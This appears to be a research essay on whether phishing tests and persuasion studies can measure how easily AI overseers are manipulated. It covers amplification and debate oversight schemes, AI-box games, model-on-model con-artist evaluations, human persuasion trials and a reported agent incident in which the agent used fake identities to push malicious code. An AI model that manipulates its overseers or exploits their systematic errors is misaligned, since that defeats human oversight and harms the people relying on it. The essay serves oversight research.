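# Simulated phishing and AI-written spear phishing as tests of human manipulability

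## What a phishing test could tell us about human overseers

An overseer is a person whose judgement is used to check, approve or train an AI system. Overseers rate a model's answers during training, and these ratings shape how the model behaves. After training, they review the code it writes and approve or block the actions it proposes. If a system can manipulate its overseer, the overseer's judgement is no longer a reliable check on it.

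Manipulation means getting someone to believe or do something by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, in which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. The distinction matters here because an overseer who changes their mind after hearing a sound argument is doing the job properly.

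Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, warned that an agent trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A more direct case came in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some safety filters, and its investigators could not tell to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional. Still, they concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success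 was narrow and rested on "human vigilance".

Human overseers have trouble judging AI output even when nothing is trying to fool them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI output and concludes that it is hard to give useful help to judges who know the AI is usually but not always right. Nobody has a comparable measurement for overseers under deliberate attack. Researchers cannot measure this directly, but simulated phishing might serve as a proxy.

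### Phishing and click rates

A phishing message poses as legitimate to make the reader click a link, give up a password or take another harmful step. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines phishing more narrowly, as an attempt to steal sensitive data such as bank account numbers. In generic phishing the attacker sends many people the same message, while in spear phishing the attacker writes for one person, using facts about that person. Trade usage is looser, and TechTarget's *spear phishing* entry also includes attacks aimed at one organisation. The lure is the story used in the message, such as a changed vacation policy.

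Many organisations run simulated phishing campaigns, sending harmless phishing emails to their own staff partly to train them and partly to see who clicks. Security teams use the results in part to assess how exposed their organisation is, according to NIST's user guide for its Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect.

The usual result of a phishing test is a click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. The rate depends on whether it is calculated from emails sent or emails delivered. If a company sends 1,000 fake emails, its spam filter stops 200 and 80 people click, the click rate is 8% of emails sent and 10% of emails delivered. A bigger problem is that the rate depends on both the message and its readers, so a company that reports 4% may have careful staff or may have sent an unconvincing email. A NIST slide shows ten click rates ranging from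 3.2% to 49.3%, without giving the denominator. NIST's researchers attribute much of the variation to the reader's context: whether the message fits what the reader was expecting that week, which details look wrong, and how much the reader worries about the consequences.

### One misled person in a tree

An amplification tree is a proposed way to handle questions that are too big for one overseer. Someone splits the question into smaller ones, a separate person (or a model imitating one) answers each, and someone combines the answers.

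Christiano and his co-authors, who did the work at OpenAI, illustrate how to break a hard question into easier ones with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The choice splits into three questions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again, into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The construction question splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. The answers to the smaller questions are then combined to answer the larger ones. In the full scheme, which they call Iterated Amplification, copies of an AI model answer the small questions while a human expert chooses the questions and combines the results. The model then trains on the combined answers, gets slightly better, and is used in the next round. A second model learns to imitate the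 expert, to save the expert's time. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of that expert.

One misleading question can corrupt the answer at the top of the tree. Suppose the person looking up comparable projects receives, along with the question, a persuasive but false account of why a ruinously expensive tunnel isn't comparable, and so leaves it out. The construction estimate for one design then comes out too low, as does the total, and the person at the top picks the wrong design from figures that look correct. Nobody higher up saw the false account. A model that had learned to imitate the misled person would probably accept it too. Because a big tree has many small questions, even rare errors add up.

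The 2018 experiments provide no evidence about how often this would happen, because they used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human and covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

Two years earlier, in October 2016, Christiano had divided the worry into two problems. He called one of them reliability amplification. An overseer, or a model imitating one, sometimes fails by chance, and the remedy is redundancy. If three copies vote and each independently fails 1% of the time, at least two fail together only about 3 times in 10,000. The group is then far more reliable than any one member, provided that two sound copies can recognise each other's good answers.

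The other problem, security amplification, is harder. *Universality and security amplification*, a follow-up post by Christiano, defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. A clever argument might persuade one person to sabotage the group. If ten copies of that person saw the same argument, it would persuade all ten, so a vote among them would not protect the group. Christiano hoped the tree could help by splitting every question into pieces too simple to carry an attack. He later said that the approach still seemed plausible to him, but that the particular way of splitting questions he had proposed could not work on its own.

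### Average and worst-case manipulability

Phishing figures mostly measure chance failures, but the failures that matter for oversight are those caused by attacks. If *p(m)* is the probability that a message *m* manipulates a given person, then average manipulability is the mean of *p(m)* over some ordinary stock of messages, and worst-case manipulability is the largest *p(m)* among all the messages an attacker could find. These can differ greatly. If 999 messages each work 5% of the time and one works 90% of the time, the average is about 5.1% but the worst case is 90%, and an attacker who can search will send the message that works best.

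How much searching would it take? Christiano tried to put numbers on this in the follow-up post. He defines the complexity of a question *Q* as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(*Q*) is the probability that a person picking questions at random, by some method that is not actively malicious, would come up with *Q*. The rarer the question, the higher its complexity, and the security of an overseer is the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack. This suggests a test, which is to write a huge number of questions and see whether any of them breaks someone. One person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week for a year, produces about 200,000. Ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspected that writers who were actually trying would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, which puts the equivalent of 100 million random questions within reach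 of a modest team.

He guessed that such a search would find no attack that worked on a careful overseer, meaning something like a thoughtful AI researcher briefed on every known problem. He felt "pretty safe" at 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) and "pretty unsafe" at 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but did not know where in between the attacks would start. His guess was also about briefed experts, and many overseers don't fit that description.

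An AI system's search may not resemble random sampling either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI agents to produce research that human reviewers accept, the remaining mistakes concentrate among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. By this argument, selection for acceptance is enough to produce the effect, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

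AISI researchers give the problem a sharper form in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They consider debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and humans answer the small questions at the bottom of the resulting tree. Suppose humans are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions they normally get, say one in a thousand. The debating systems might still steer the argument so that nearly every question reaching a human is one that humans get wrong. The humans would then be wrong nearly all the time, even though the measured ε was correct for normal questions. Developers can see which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume or establish how often humans get those questions right.

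A commenter on the post asked how anyone could establish that an overseer had made a mistake, given that many of the questions worth asking an overseer have no known answer. The reply was that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time can supply a better answer. That seems right for those cases. Phishing tests avoid the problem because the experimenter wrote the fake message and so knows that believing it was a mistake.

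### Why nobody has measured the worst case

The most direct experiment would be to let a capable AI system try as hard as it can to manipulate real overseers into real harm, and count how often it succeeds. No ethics board would allow it. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, say that experimenters cannot defend inducing real harm, so they used low-stakes substitutes. Participants talked with a model about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then decided whether to give up some or all of a small bonus, which was $3 for American participants in the policy task. The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants at the end what was real. The policy task also barred people from leaving the browser window, so they could not look up the charity and find that it did not exist, whereas an overseer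 at work can usually look things up. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, noting that an online study differs from real life and that theirs carried no real-world harm.

The other option is to make the attempt harmless and ask for full consent. But a person who knows that the next message is fake will read it as fake, so the test loses ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles the real situation it is meant to tell us about. Automated tests do not solve this problem. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, lists five ways of studying influence: checking whether a model refuses to influence people, running it against simulated users, having experts attack it, monitoring real chat logs, and running randomised trials with human participants. Gausen considers the trials the gold standard, because influence depends on who the person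 is, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place. A transcript of the model's half of the conversation leaves out most of this information.

Simulated phishing is a semi-consented test, which puts it between the two extremes. Employees commonly know that their employer sometimes sends fake phishing emails, but not when or how they will arrive, or which messages are fake. (Testing people with no consent at all is also possible, and has caused trouble.) The fake arrives in the middle of a working day, among real messages the employee has to deal with. Unlike a volunteer in a deception game, the employee has no particular reason to be on guard at that moment.

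Whether that advantage is enough depends on details that differ a great deal between studies. Five questions bring most of them out.

1. What did the subjects know? Briefing can range from nothing, through a general staff policy, to an announcement that some of today's emails are fake. People told to look for fakes are doing a different task from people clearing an inbox.
2. What did they stand to lose? An employee who believes an email is real thinks a password or a salary payment is at stake. A volunteer may be risking a bonus, or a few points.
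3. What was the attacker free to do? One email that a committee approved in advance is a weak attack. An attacker who may research the target, reply, and try again next week is much closer to what an overseer would face.
4. What counted as success? Clicking a link is a small act, and some people click out of curiosity or even suspicion. Typing in a password is a stronger sign that the deception worked, and approving something harmful is stronger still.
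5. Did the study measure an average or a maximum? The highest click rate in a campaign is the maximum over the few messages somebody happened to write. It puts a floor under the worst case for those readers, and the worst case could be a long way above it.

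## Games and laboratory tests with willing volunteers

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offered to play the part of an AI in what became the AI-box game. The game grew out of his argument that an AI much smarter than its makers would make them want to let it out. He was replying to people who held that an advanced AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its makers, because they could always refuse to release it.

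Two people talk by text for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum, $10 in the first game (March 2002, against Nathan Russell) and $20 in the second (July 2002, against David McFadzean). Those two games had only two agreed rules, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote down the other rules afterwards, though he says he had followed those for the AI player all along.

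The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as $100 after the game. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may otherwise resist by any means, including stubbornness or dropping out of character. If the gatekeeper inspects the imaginary AI's source code, the AI player makes up the results.

Yudkowsky's write-up implies that he won, since he refuses to tell readers how he did it. Other players have since reported wins. Tuxedage announced two and proposed changes to the rules in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a losing gatekeeper's account. A commenter on *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* thought the old game was trivially easy for any gatekeeper who wanted to win.

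Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, because the players may reveal nothing except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because readers who saw the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them, which they can't say about an argument they haven't seen. But secrecy also removes most of the evidence about what happened. The gatekeeper may have fallen for a trick, heard a decent argument, got tired, or agreed to report a loss so that other people would take AI risk more seriously. Nobody knows how many games went unreported, either. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. A reader, Hal Finney, suggested questioning the gatekeeper in public beforehand so that others could see how firm they were, which would have helped a little.

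Even with full transcripts, the game would be an odd test of an overseer. Under the rules, the gatekeeper loses only by knowingly choosing to release the AI, whereas an overseer who approves bad code normally doesn't know it is bad. The AI player can also win with a good argument for release, which isn't manipulation in the sense used here. Yudkowsky sketched a variant closer to an overseer's position but left it for others to run. In that variant, the AI also wins by getting the gatekeeper to accept a harmful gift, and a third person reads the chat to judge whether this happened.

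The gatekeeper knows everything about the test except what the AI player will say, and stands to lose a little pride. The AI player can talk live with one known person for two hours and is allowed to lie, which is unusual freedom for an attacker. The AI player succeeds if the gatekeeper deliberately releases the AI. A handful of games between volunteers can't establish how often people give in on average, and a reported win shows at most that one person gave in once.

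### Models that deceive other models

Two OpenAI tests replace the human volunteer with a language model. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays the target, who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, one model has a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get the other to say it. It wins only if the other model says the word first and cannot guess afterwards that it was the codeword. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports results for both tests, using the older model GPT-4o as the target. GPT-4.5 got at least some money in 57% of its conversations and won 72% of its codeword games.

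Earlier models had done worse. OpenAI's o1 won 40% of its codeword games and GPT-4o won 30%, according to figures the UK AI Security Institute quotes in the notes to its own version of the test. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reported that o1 succeeded at MakeMePay about 25% of the time before OpenAI applied its safety measures and about 11% afterwards. That drop suggests that the score depends on both how well a model can manipulate and how willing it is to try.

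Which model manipulates best also depends on the test. GPT-4.5 got paid most often, partly because it came up with the tactic of asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research, an OpenAI system built for long research tasks, took the most money, 21% of everything the marks had. But it won only 24% of its codeword games, a smaller share than GPT-4o won.

A bigger problem is that the victim's gullibility is a setting. *Make Me Pay*, the UK AI Security Institute's public version of the test, offers three victims. The balanced one is set up to be careful with money, and the generous one to hand it over as soon as it can. The guarded one is warned that the other party will try to deceive it and is instructed to give nothing away. OpenAI offers no evidence that any particular setting behaves like a person. The first two of the five questions barely apply here, since GPT-4o, which plays the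 victim, has no working day to interrupt and no money to lose.

The tests are, however, cheap to repeat. OpenAI's earlier MakeMeSay figures came from 50 codewords played 32 times each, or 1,600 games per model, which would be a large and expensive study with people. The tests may help researchers notice that a new model behaves differently from the last one. OpenAI said in the GPT-4.5 document that it was reconsidering its approach because persuasion in the real world also depends on personalisation and on contact over time. TakeOverBench tracks MakeMeSay scores on its page *Persuasion & manipulation*, where it asks researchers to test models on people instead. The page had gone 13 months without a new score.

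In a talk, Gausen describes social deduction games that AISI ran with 16,000 people, in which players try to work out who or what they are dealing with. Participants had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI, but the AI systems were still better than humans at getting secrets out of them. Gausen gives no percentages, so it is hard to say how much better.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

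In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) report a more informative game, which had people in both roles and paid them for playing well. The study also appears under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 Americans online and assigned 888 to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that is now several generations old.

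Everyone answered ten questions with two options each. Some were trivia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch is famous for *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and only the persuader knew which. The pair then had two to three minutes to chat.

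Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They could not search the web. Everyone earned £5. The 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with a partner got another £10, as did the 50 most successful human persuaders. The bonus therefore averaged about 70 pence per quiz taker, spread over ten answers.

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

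When Claude argued for a wrong answer, its partners chose that answer 45.7% of the time. People working alone were already wrong on about 30% of questions, so Claude's deception added about 15 percentage points, or roughly a third of the errors its partners made on those questions. People also differed widely in how often they followed Claude's advice. Counting honest and deceptive advice together, some quiz takers went along with Claude on one question in ten and others on all ten.

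Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. At the first question, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human's. The gap then narrowed by about one point per question, to roughly four points by the tenth. Human persuaders did as well at the end as at the start. Almost all of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Compliance with that advice fell by about 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its honest advice did not fall significantly.

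Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in unplanned analyses. They picked out cases where a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such a case, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Similar cases with a human persuader made no significant difference.

This quiz is limited evidence that overseers will learn to discount a deceptive model, because about half of its advice was false by design, and some of it concerned things most people know, such as who wrote *1984*. An overseer would have far fewer chances to learn if a model misled them once in a thousand answers, on points they could not easily check.

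Knowing that the partner was an AI doesn't seem to have been what protected people. Of those who chatted with Claude, 91% correctly identified it as an AI. About half of those with a human partner wrongly thought it was an AI, and they complied about as often as the rest, although this comparison had little statistical power. Style may matter more. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the humans, and used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often, which was associated with higher compliance.

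A follow-up with 559 people used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% when participants answered alone, 83.6% with honest advice and 57.8% with deceptive advice, and the model's influence again declined over the ten questions. The comparison between DeepSeek and humans is weaker because the follow-up had no human persuaders and used those from the first study instead.

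Of the tests in this section, the quiz probably comes closest to an overseer's job. A person chooses between two answers with advice from an AI system, and the experimenters know which answer is right (or, for the forecasts, find out two weeks later). But the attacker was fairly weak. It had three minutes per question, no information about its partner beyond the chat, and one fixed set of instructions that nobody had tuned. The 15 points are an average for that attacker, and a determined search for what works best could raise the figure a good deal.

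### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues hid more from participants in their Google DeepMind study, published in March 2026. People in the finance task believed they were trying out an AI investment platform, and people in the health task believed they were trying out an AI health platform. Each task ran in the US (3,749 participants), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762). The model was Gemini 3 Pro.

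Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy task, they said how far they supported a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance task, they split an imaginary $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. About a third then chatted with a model instructed to push them towards one side using manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a model that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent facts. The rest, the control group, read cards that also argued for one side. Everyone then gave their view again.

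Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards favoured. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. They also offered participants two chances to act, one free and one that cost money. The free action was signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The other was giving up some of their bonus or, in the finance task, staking an extra $1 on their chosen mix of funds.

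The percentages below come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of the outcome were twice as high with the model instructed to manipulate as with the cards. An interval that includes 1 means that there may have been no effect.

| Task | Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model with instructions to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
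|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance | Free action | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance | Paid action | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Public policy | Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
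| Public policy | Free action | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Public policy | Paid action | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Health | Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health | Free action | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health | Paid action | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. It changed beliefs much more than behaviour, and its only clear effect on behaviour was on what people did with their money in the finance task. In the health task, the model without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made its conversations about health dull, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic.

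The odds ratios probably overstate the gap between the tasks. The manipulative model strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible people in health and 49% in finance, yet the odds ratio is close to 1 for health and nearly 5 for finance. The ratios differ this much because they compare the model with cards, and the health cards, written to look like focus group reviews, worked very well, while the finance cards, written to look like analysts' opinions, worked badly. The study also had no group that gave their view twice with nothing in between, so we don't know how many people would have shifted anyway.

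Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing from those in the US and the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, the Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to commit money. An estimate of how manipulable reviewers are in one country may therefore be a poor guide to reviewers in another.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked whether the model's use of manipulative tactics predicted its success. They had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Despite this gap, the results of the instructed and uninstructed versions did not differ significantly on any of the policy task's four outcomes.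 Across all three tasks, they differed significantly on only three of twelve outcomes.

Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while casting doubt on other sources and blaming an out-group were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These correlations are weak evidence of the tactics' effects, because a model may well appeal to fear when somebody is already resisting. The automated judge was also unreliable on difficult cases, matching human labels only 57% of the time.

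Still, the result suggests that counting manipulative phrases in transcripts is a poor way to predict what people will do, even though it would be much cheaper for developers than recruiting thousands of participants.

The result also raises doubt about what the study measured, because in finance and policy a model instructed not to deceive anyone did almost as well as one instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, whatever caused it. Some of the 65% who changed their minds in the finance task may have heard a good argument for the other fund. Unlike the quiz, the finance task had no right answer to check their choices against.

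Participants knew they were in a study but not what it was about, and they had a few dollars at stake. The attacker had one conversation of at least five exchanges, and an ethics committee had to approve its instructions. The figures are averages across all participants, and no one searched for the most effective approach.

### What consent costs

The main strength of these tests is random assignment. Researchers needed the solo group to separate Claude's influence from ordinary ignorance of trivia. The tests with people also use dialogue, so the attacker can answer objections, which a single email doesn't allow. Other researchers can repeat these tests because Akbulut and colleagues released their materials and Liu and colleagues put their data and code online.

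Games and laboratory tests can record a person's judgement as well as the resulting action. Quiz takers with Claude as a partner were 78.9% confident in their answers on average, against 66.5% for those working alone. With honest and deceptive advice about equally common, their overall accuracy comes to about 69%, slightly below the solo group's 70%. The conversations made them more confident but no more accurate, which is worrying in an overseer.

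The drawbacks of consent are harder to measure. One is that participants expect deception. The gatekeeper expects it for two hours, and the quiz takers were warned that the advice might be unhelpful. That ought to make people more careful than they would be at work, so the tests would understate how manipulable they are. Google DeepMind's cover stories reduced this problem, though participants still knew they were in an experiment.

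Another limitation of these tests is that little depends on the outcome. A quiz taker who picks the wrong painter loses a few pence and doesn't have to explain the mistake to colleagues. Liu and colleagues note that changing one's mind in their quiz had hardly any social consequences, which may have made persuasion easier. Losing is also a normal part of a game, and a gatekeeper who loses may even enjoy telling people about it. An overseer with a job to protect might check more carefully, in which case the tests would overstate how easily overseers can be manipulated.

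Researchers also limit how aggressive the attacker can be when the targets are volunteers. When Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants instead, they could let the model behave more aggressively than they considered acceptable with people. When instructed to manipulate, the model used a manipulative tactic in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate with real participants. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to how the simulated participants behaved, which is another reason to be wary of tests like MakeMePay.

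Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to run tests with higher stakes, such as tests on deeply held personal beliefs, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's own summary of the research (King, 2026). For now, the expectation of deception and the low stakes bias the results in opposite directions, and neither study measured the size of either effect. The 15 points that Claude's deception added in the quiz could therefore be too high or too low an estimate for people doing their ordinary work.

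## Indiana University, 2005: phishing students without consent

In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues at Indiana University sent students fake emails that led to a page asking for their university passwords. None of the students had agreed to take part or knew that an experiment was under way, and the passwords they typed were real. The researchers wanted to find out how much it helps an attacker to know who the target's friends are (*Social Phishing*, 2005).

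### The experiment

The researchers wrote a program that read friendships from public pages on social networking sites, and quickly built a database of tens of thousands of relationships. They matched it against the university's address book, because their ethics approval covered only Indiana students. From the matches they picked people aged 18 to 24 who had disclosed a lot about themselves online. The sample therefore represents likely phishing victims better than it does typical students.

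Students in the main group received an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. Both emails linked to a site whose web address clearly did not belong to the university. An attempt counted as a success only if the student entered a valid username and password on the site. The university's login system checked the passwords, so the researchers never had to store them.

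Of the 94 students who got the email from a stranger, 15 (16%) gave a valid password, compared with 349 of the 487 (72%) who got it under a friend's name. These are shares of everyone targeted, and the click rates must have been at least as high. The stranger group was small, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 9% to 23%, but even at the top of that range, using a friend's name tripled the success rate. The only personal information the attack used was who the students' friends were.

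The result surprised Jagatic and colleagues. Their slides about the study show that they chose their sample size assuming 5% to 10% of students would fall for the attack. That is a reason to be careful with expert guesses about manipulability, including Christiano's guess about well-briefed overseers.

Idle curiosity probably explains few of the successes. After a student logged in, the fake site displayed a false message that the server was busy and they should try again later. Many did, and some entered their passwords more than 80 times.

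A programming error spoiled a third version of the test, which was meant to look like a message forwarded from a group of friends. The program instead sent each email to the person who had supposedly written it, with someone else's name on it. Even so, 139 of 260 recipients (53%) gave up their passwords. The three groups total 841 people, but the researchers reported that 921 people received phishing emails and did not account for the other 80.

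Women gave up their passwords more often than men when the email appeared to come from a friend (77% to 65%). The apparent sender's sex mattered mainly for men, 68% of whom fell for an email from a woman and 53% for one from a man. Among women, 76% fell for an email from a woman and 78% for one from a man. The 2007 version of *Social Phishing* concludes that a sender of the opposite sex worked better on both men and women, but the two-point difference among women could easily be chance.

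Students of computing and related subjects were the hardest to fool. None of them gave a password when the email seemed to come from a stranger, but 36% did when it seemed to come from a friend. Many people who oversee AI systems have similar training, so 36% may be a better estimate for them than 72%. The attack was also limited, since each student got only one email, the sender could not reply to questions, and nobody tested different wordings to find the most effective one.

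### Approval, debriefing and complaints

The ethics board exempted the collection of public data from oversight and gave the phishing attack a full review. US federal rules allow a board to waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and subjects get relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The researchers argued that briefing students beforehand would distort the result, and the board granted the waiver.

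The experiment ran from Thursday to Sunday. On Sunday, the researchers sent a debriefing email to the people they had phished and to the 810 people whose names they had used as senders. The email linked to a website and an anonymous blog. The blog collected 440 posts in three days, most of them supportive, before the researchers closed it because of abuse, some of it from outsiders attacking students who had complained.

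The campus support centre received 30 complaints (1.7% of the 1,731 people involved). The researchers excluded the seven people (0.4%) who asked to be removed from the study.

These low numbers don't prove that few people minded. About 500 students had typed in their passwords, but nobody admitted it on the blog, though several people said they were speaking for a friend. People too embarrassed to admit anonymously that they had been fooled may also have been reluctant to file a complaint. Some of those who did object were furious, and some wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. Many believed that the researchers had broken into their email accounts. Some of the students whose names the researchers had used thought they had a computer virus and may have changed their passwords unnecessarily near the end of the semester.

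### From no consent to full consent

The Indiana students did not know beforehand that they might be tested. Staff covered by a general workplace policy know only that their employer runs such tests. UC San Diego gave this kind of notice in 2023, when it extended its mock phishing from one division to all academic and administrative staff.

In a briefing without dates, people learn about a specific campaign but not when the emails will arrive. UC Santa Cruz's *Simulated Phishing Awareness Campaign* (2020) announced tests over the coming academic year and asked people to react as they would to a real phishing email. The university had sent one fake email the month before to get a baseline.

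Subjects can also consent under a cover story that disguises the study's purpose, as did the participants who thought they were trying out Google DeepMind's investment platform. Subjects who give full consent know what the test is and when it is happening, like the gatekeeper in an AI-box game.

People can consent individually to a phishing test and still be surprised by it. Berkeley Lab's *Simulated Phishing* page invited employees to sign up for fake phishing emails, and the lab sent them only to those who did. The drawback is that volunteers are probably more interested in security than their colleagues are.

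Workplace tests often resemble the Indiana study more than such notices suggest. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) surveyed 793 people in the UK. Of the 179 who had been through a simulated phishing campaign at work, 64% said nobody had told them about it in advance.

### Arguments over waiving consent

The main argument for waiving consent is that people who expect a fake email behave differently. kc (2009), in *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, a post on the blog of the internet research group CAIDA, replied that researchers should measure the difference before assuming it ruins the study. People who know a researcher will watch them for the next hour will probably change their behavior, but it is less clear that they would keep this up for a year. kc also asked what was wrong with a conservative estimate. If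 phishing is a big problem, even an estimate that is too low should persuade policymakers to act. This argument works well when the aim is to show that a problem exists, but less well for tests of overseers, because underestimating how easily they are manipulated could lead a developer to trust a check that doesn't work.

Defenders of waivers also argue that the risk is small, since the researchers keep no passwords and most people receive real phishing anyway. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a set of ethical guidelines for computer security research, gives this argument some support by advising ethics boards to compare a study's risks with what people already experience in normal computer use. But it also asks researchers to respect people who are affected by a study without being its targets. The Indiana study had 810 such people, and it was hardly an everyday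 event for them to have fake emails sent to their friends in their names.

Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson, one of the Indiana researchers, argued in 2007 that the right to know the truth, "although laudable", is not a recognised absolute right, and that the federal rules permit deception and waivers. Some critics of the Indiana study replied that the waiver had violated the students' right to ethical treatment. Finn and Jakobsson seem correct about the rules, but a deception that the rules permit can still be unfair to the person deceived. *The Menlo Report* starts from the principle that taking part in research is voluntary and follows from informed consent, so researchers have to justify a waiver as an exception.

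Finn and Jakobsson went further and suggested that debriefing might do more harm than the deception. Indiana researchers had already skipped debriefing in a study of eBay customers that followed the student experiment. They reasoned that debriefing was the only step that could harm the subjects, according to *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought* (2006). The eBay study found that an attack might fool as many as 14% of its targets.

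kc thought this argument refuted itself, because it treats people's anger at being deceived as a reason to deceive them more thoroughly. *The Menlo Report* is more open to it. Its drafters accept that a researcher may try to justify skipping the debriefing by arguing that subjects would suffer more from learning of the deception than from a real attack, and they leave the ethics board to weigh that against the value of the research. They also note that a board may require debriefing to repair lost trust. There is a practical objection too: subjects who never learn of a study can't complain or withdraw, so the researchers lose their best evidence about whether it did any harm. Everything known about the reactions at Indiana came to light because the researchers told people what they had done.

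Companies that test their own staff can mostly avoid this debate because, as kc observed, a commercial firm's internal tests need no approval from an ethics board. Employees' anger is often the practical limit on what these companies send.

### Two lures that caused an outcry

On 14 December 2020 employees of GoDaddy, the world's largest registrar of internet domain names, received an email that promised a $650 holiday bonus and asked them to fill in some details by that Friday. The Copper Courier (2020) reported that two days later the company's security chief told about 500 people that they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake a training course. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees that year, during the pandemic. Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, had sent its staff a similar fake email in September, promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000,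 and had apologised.

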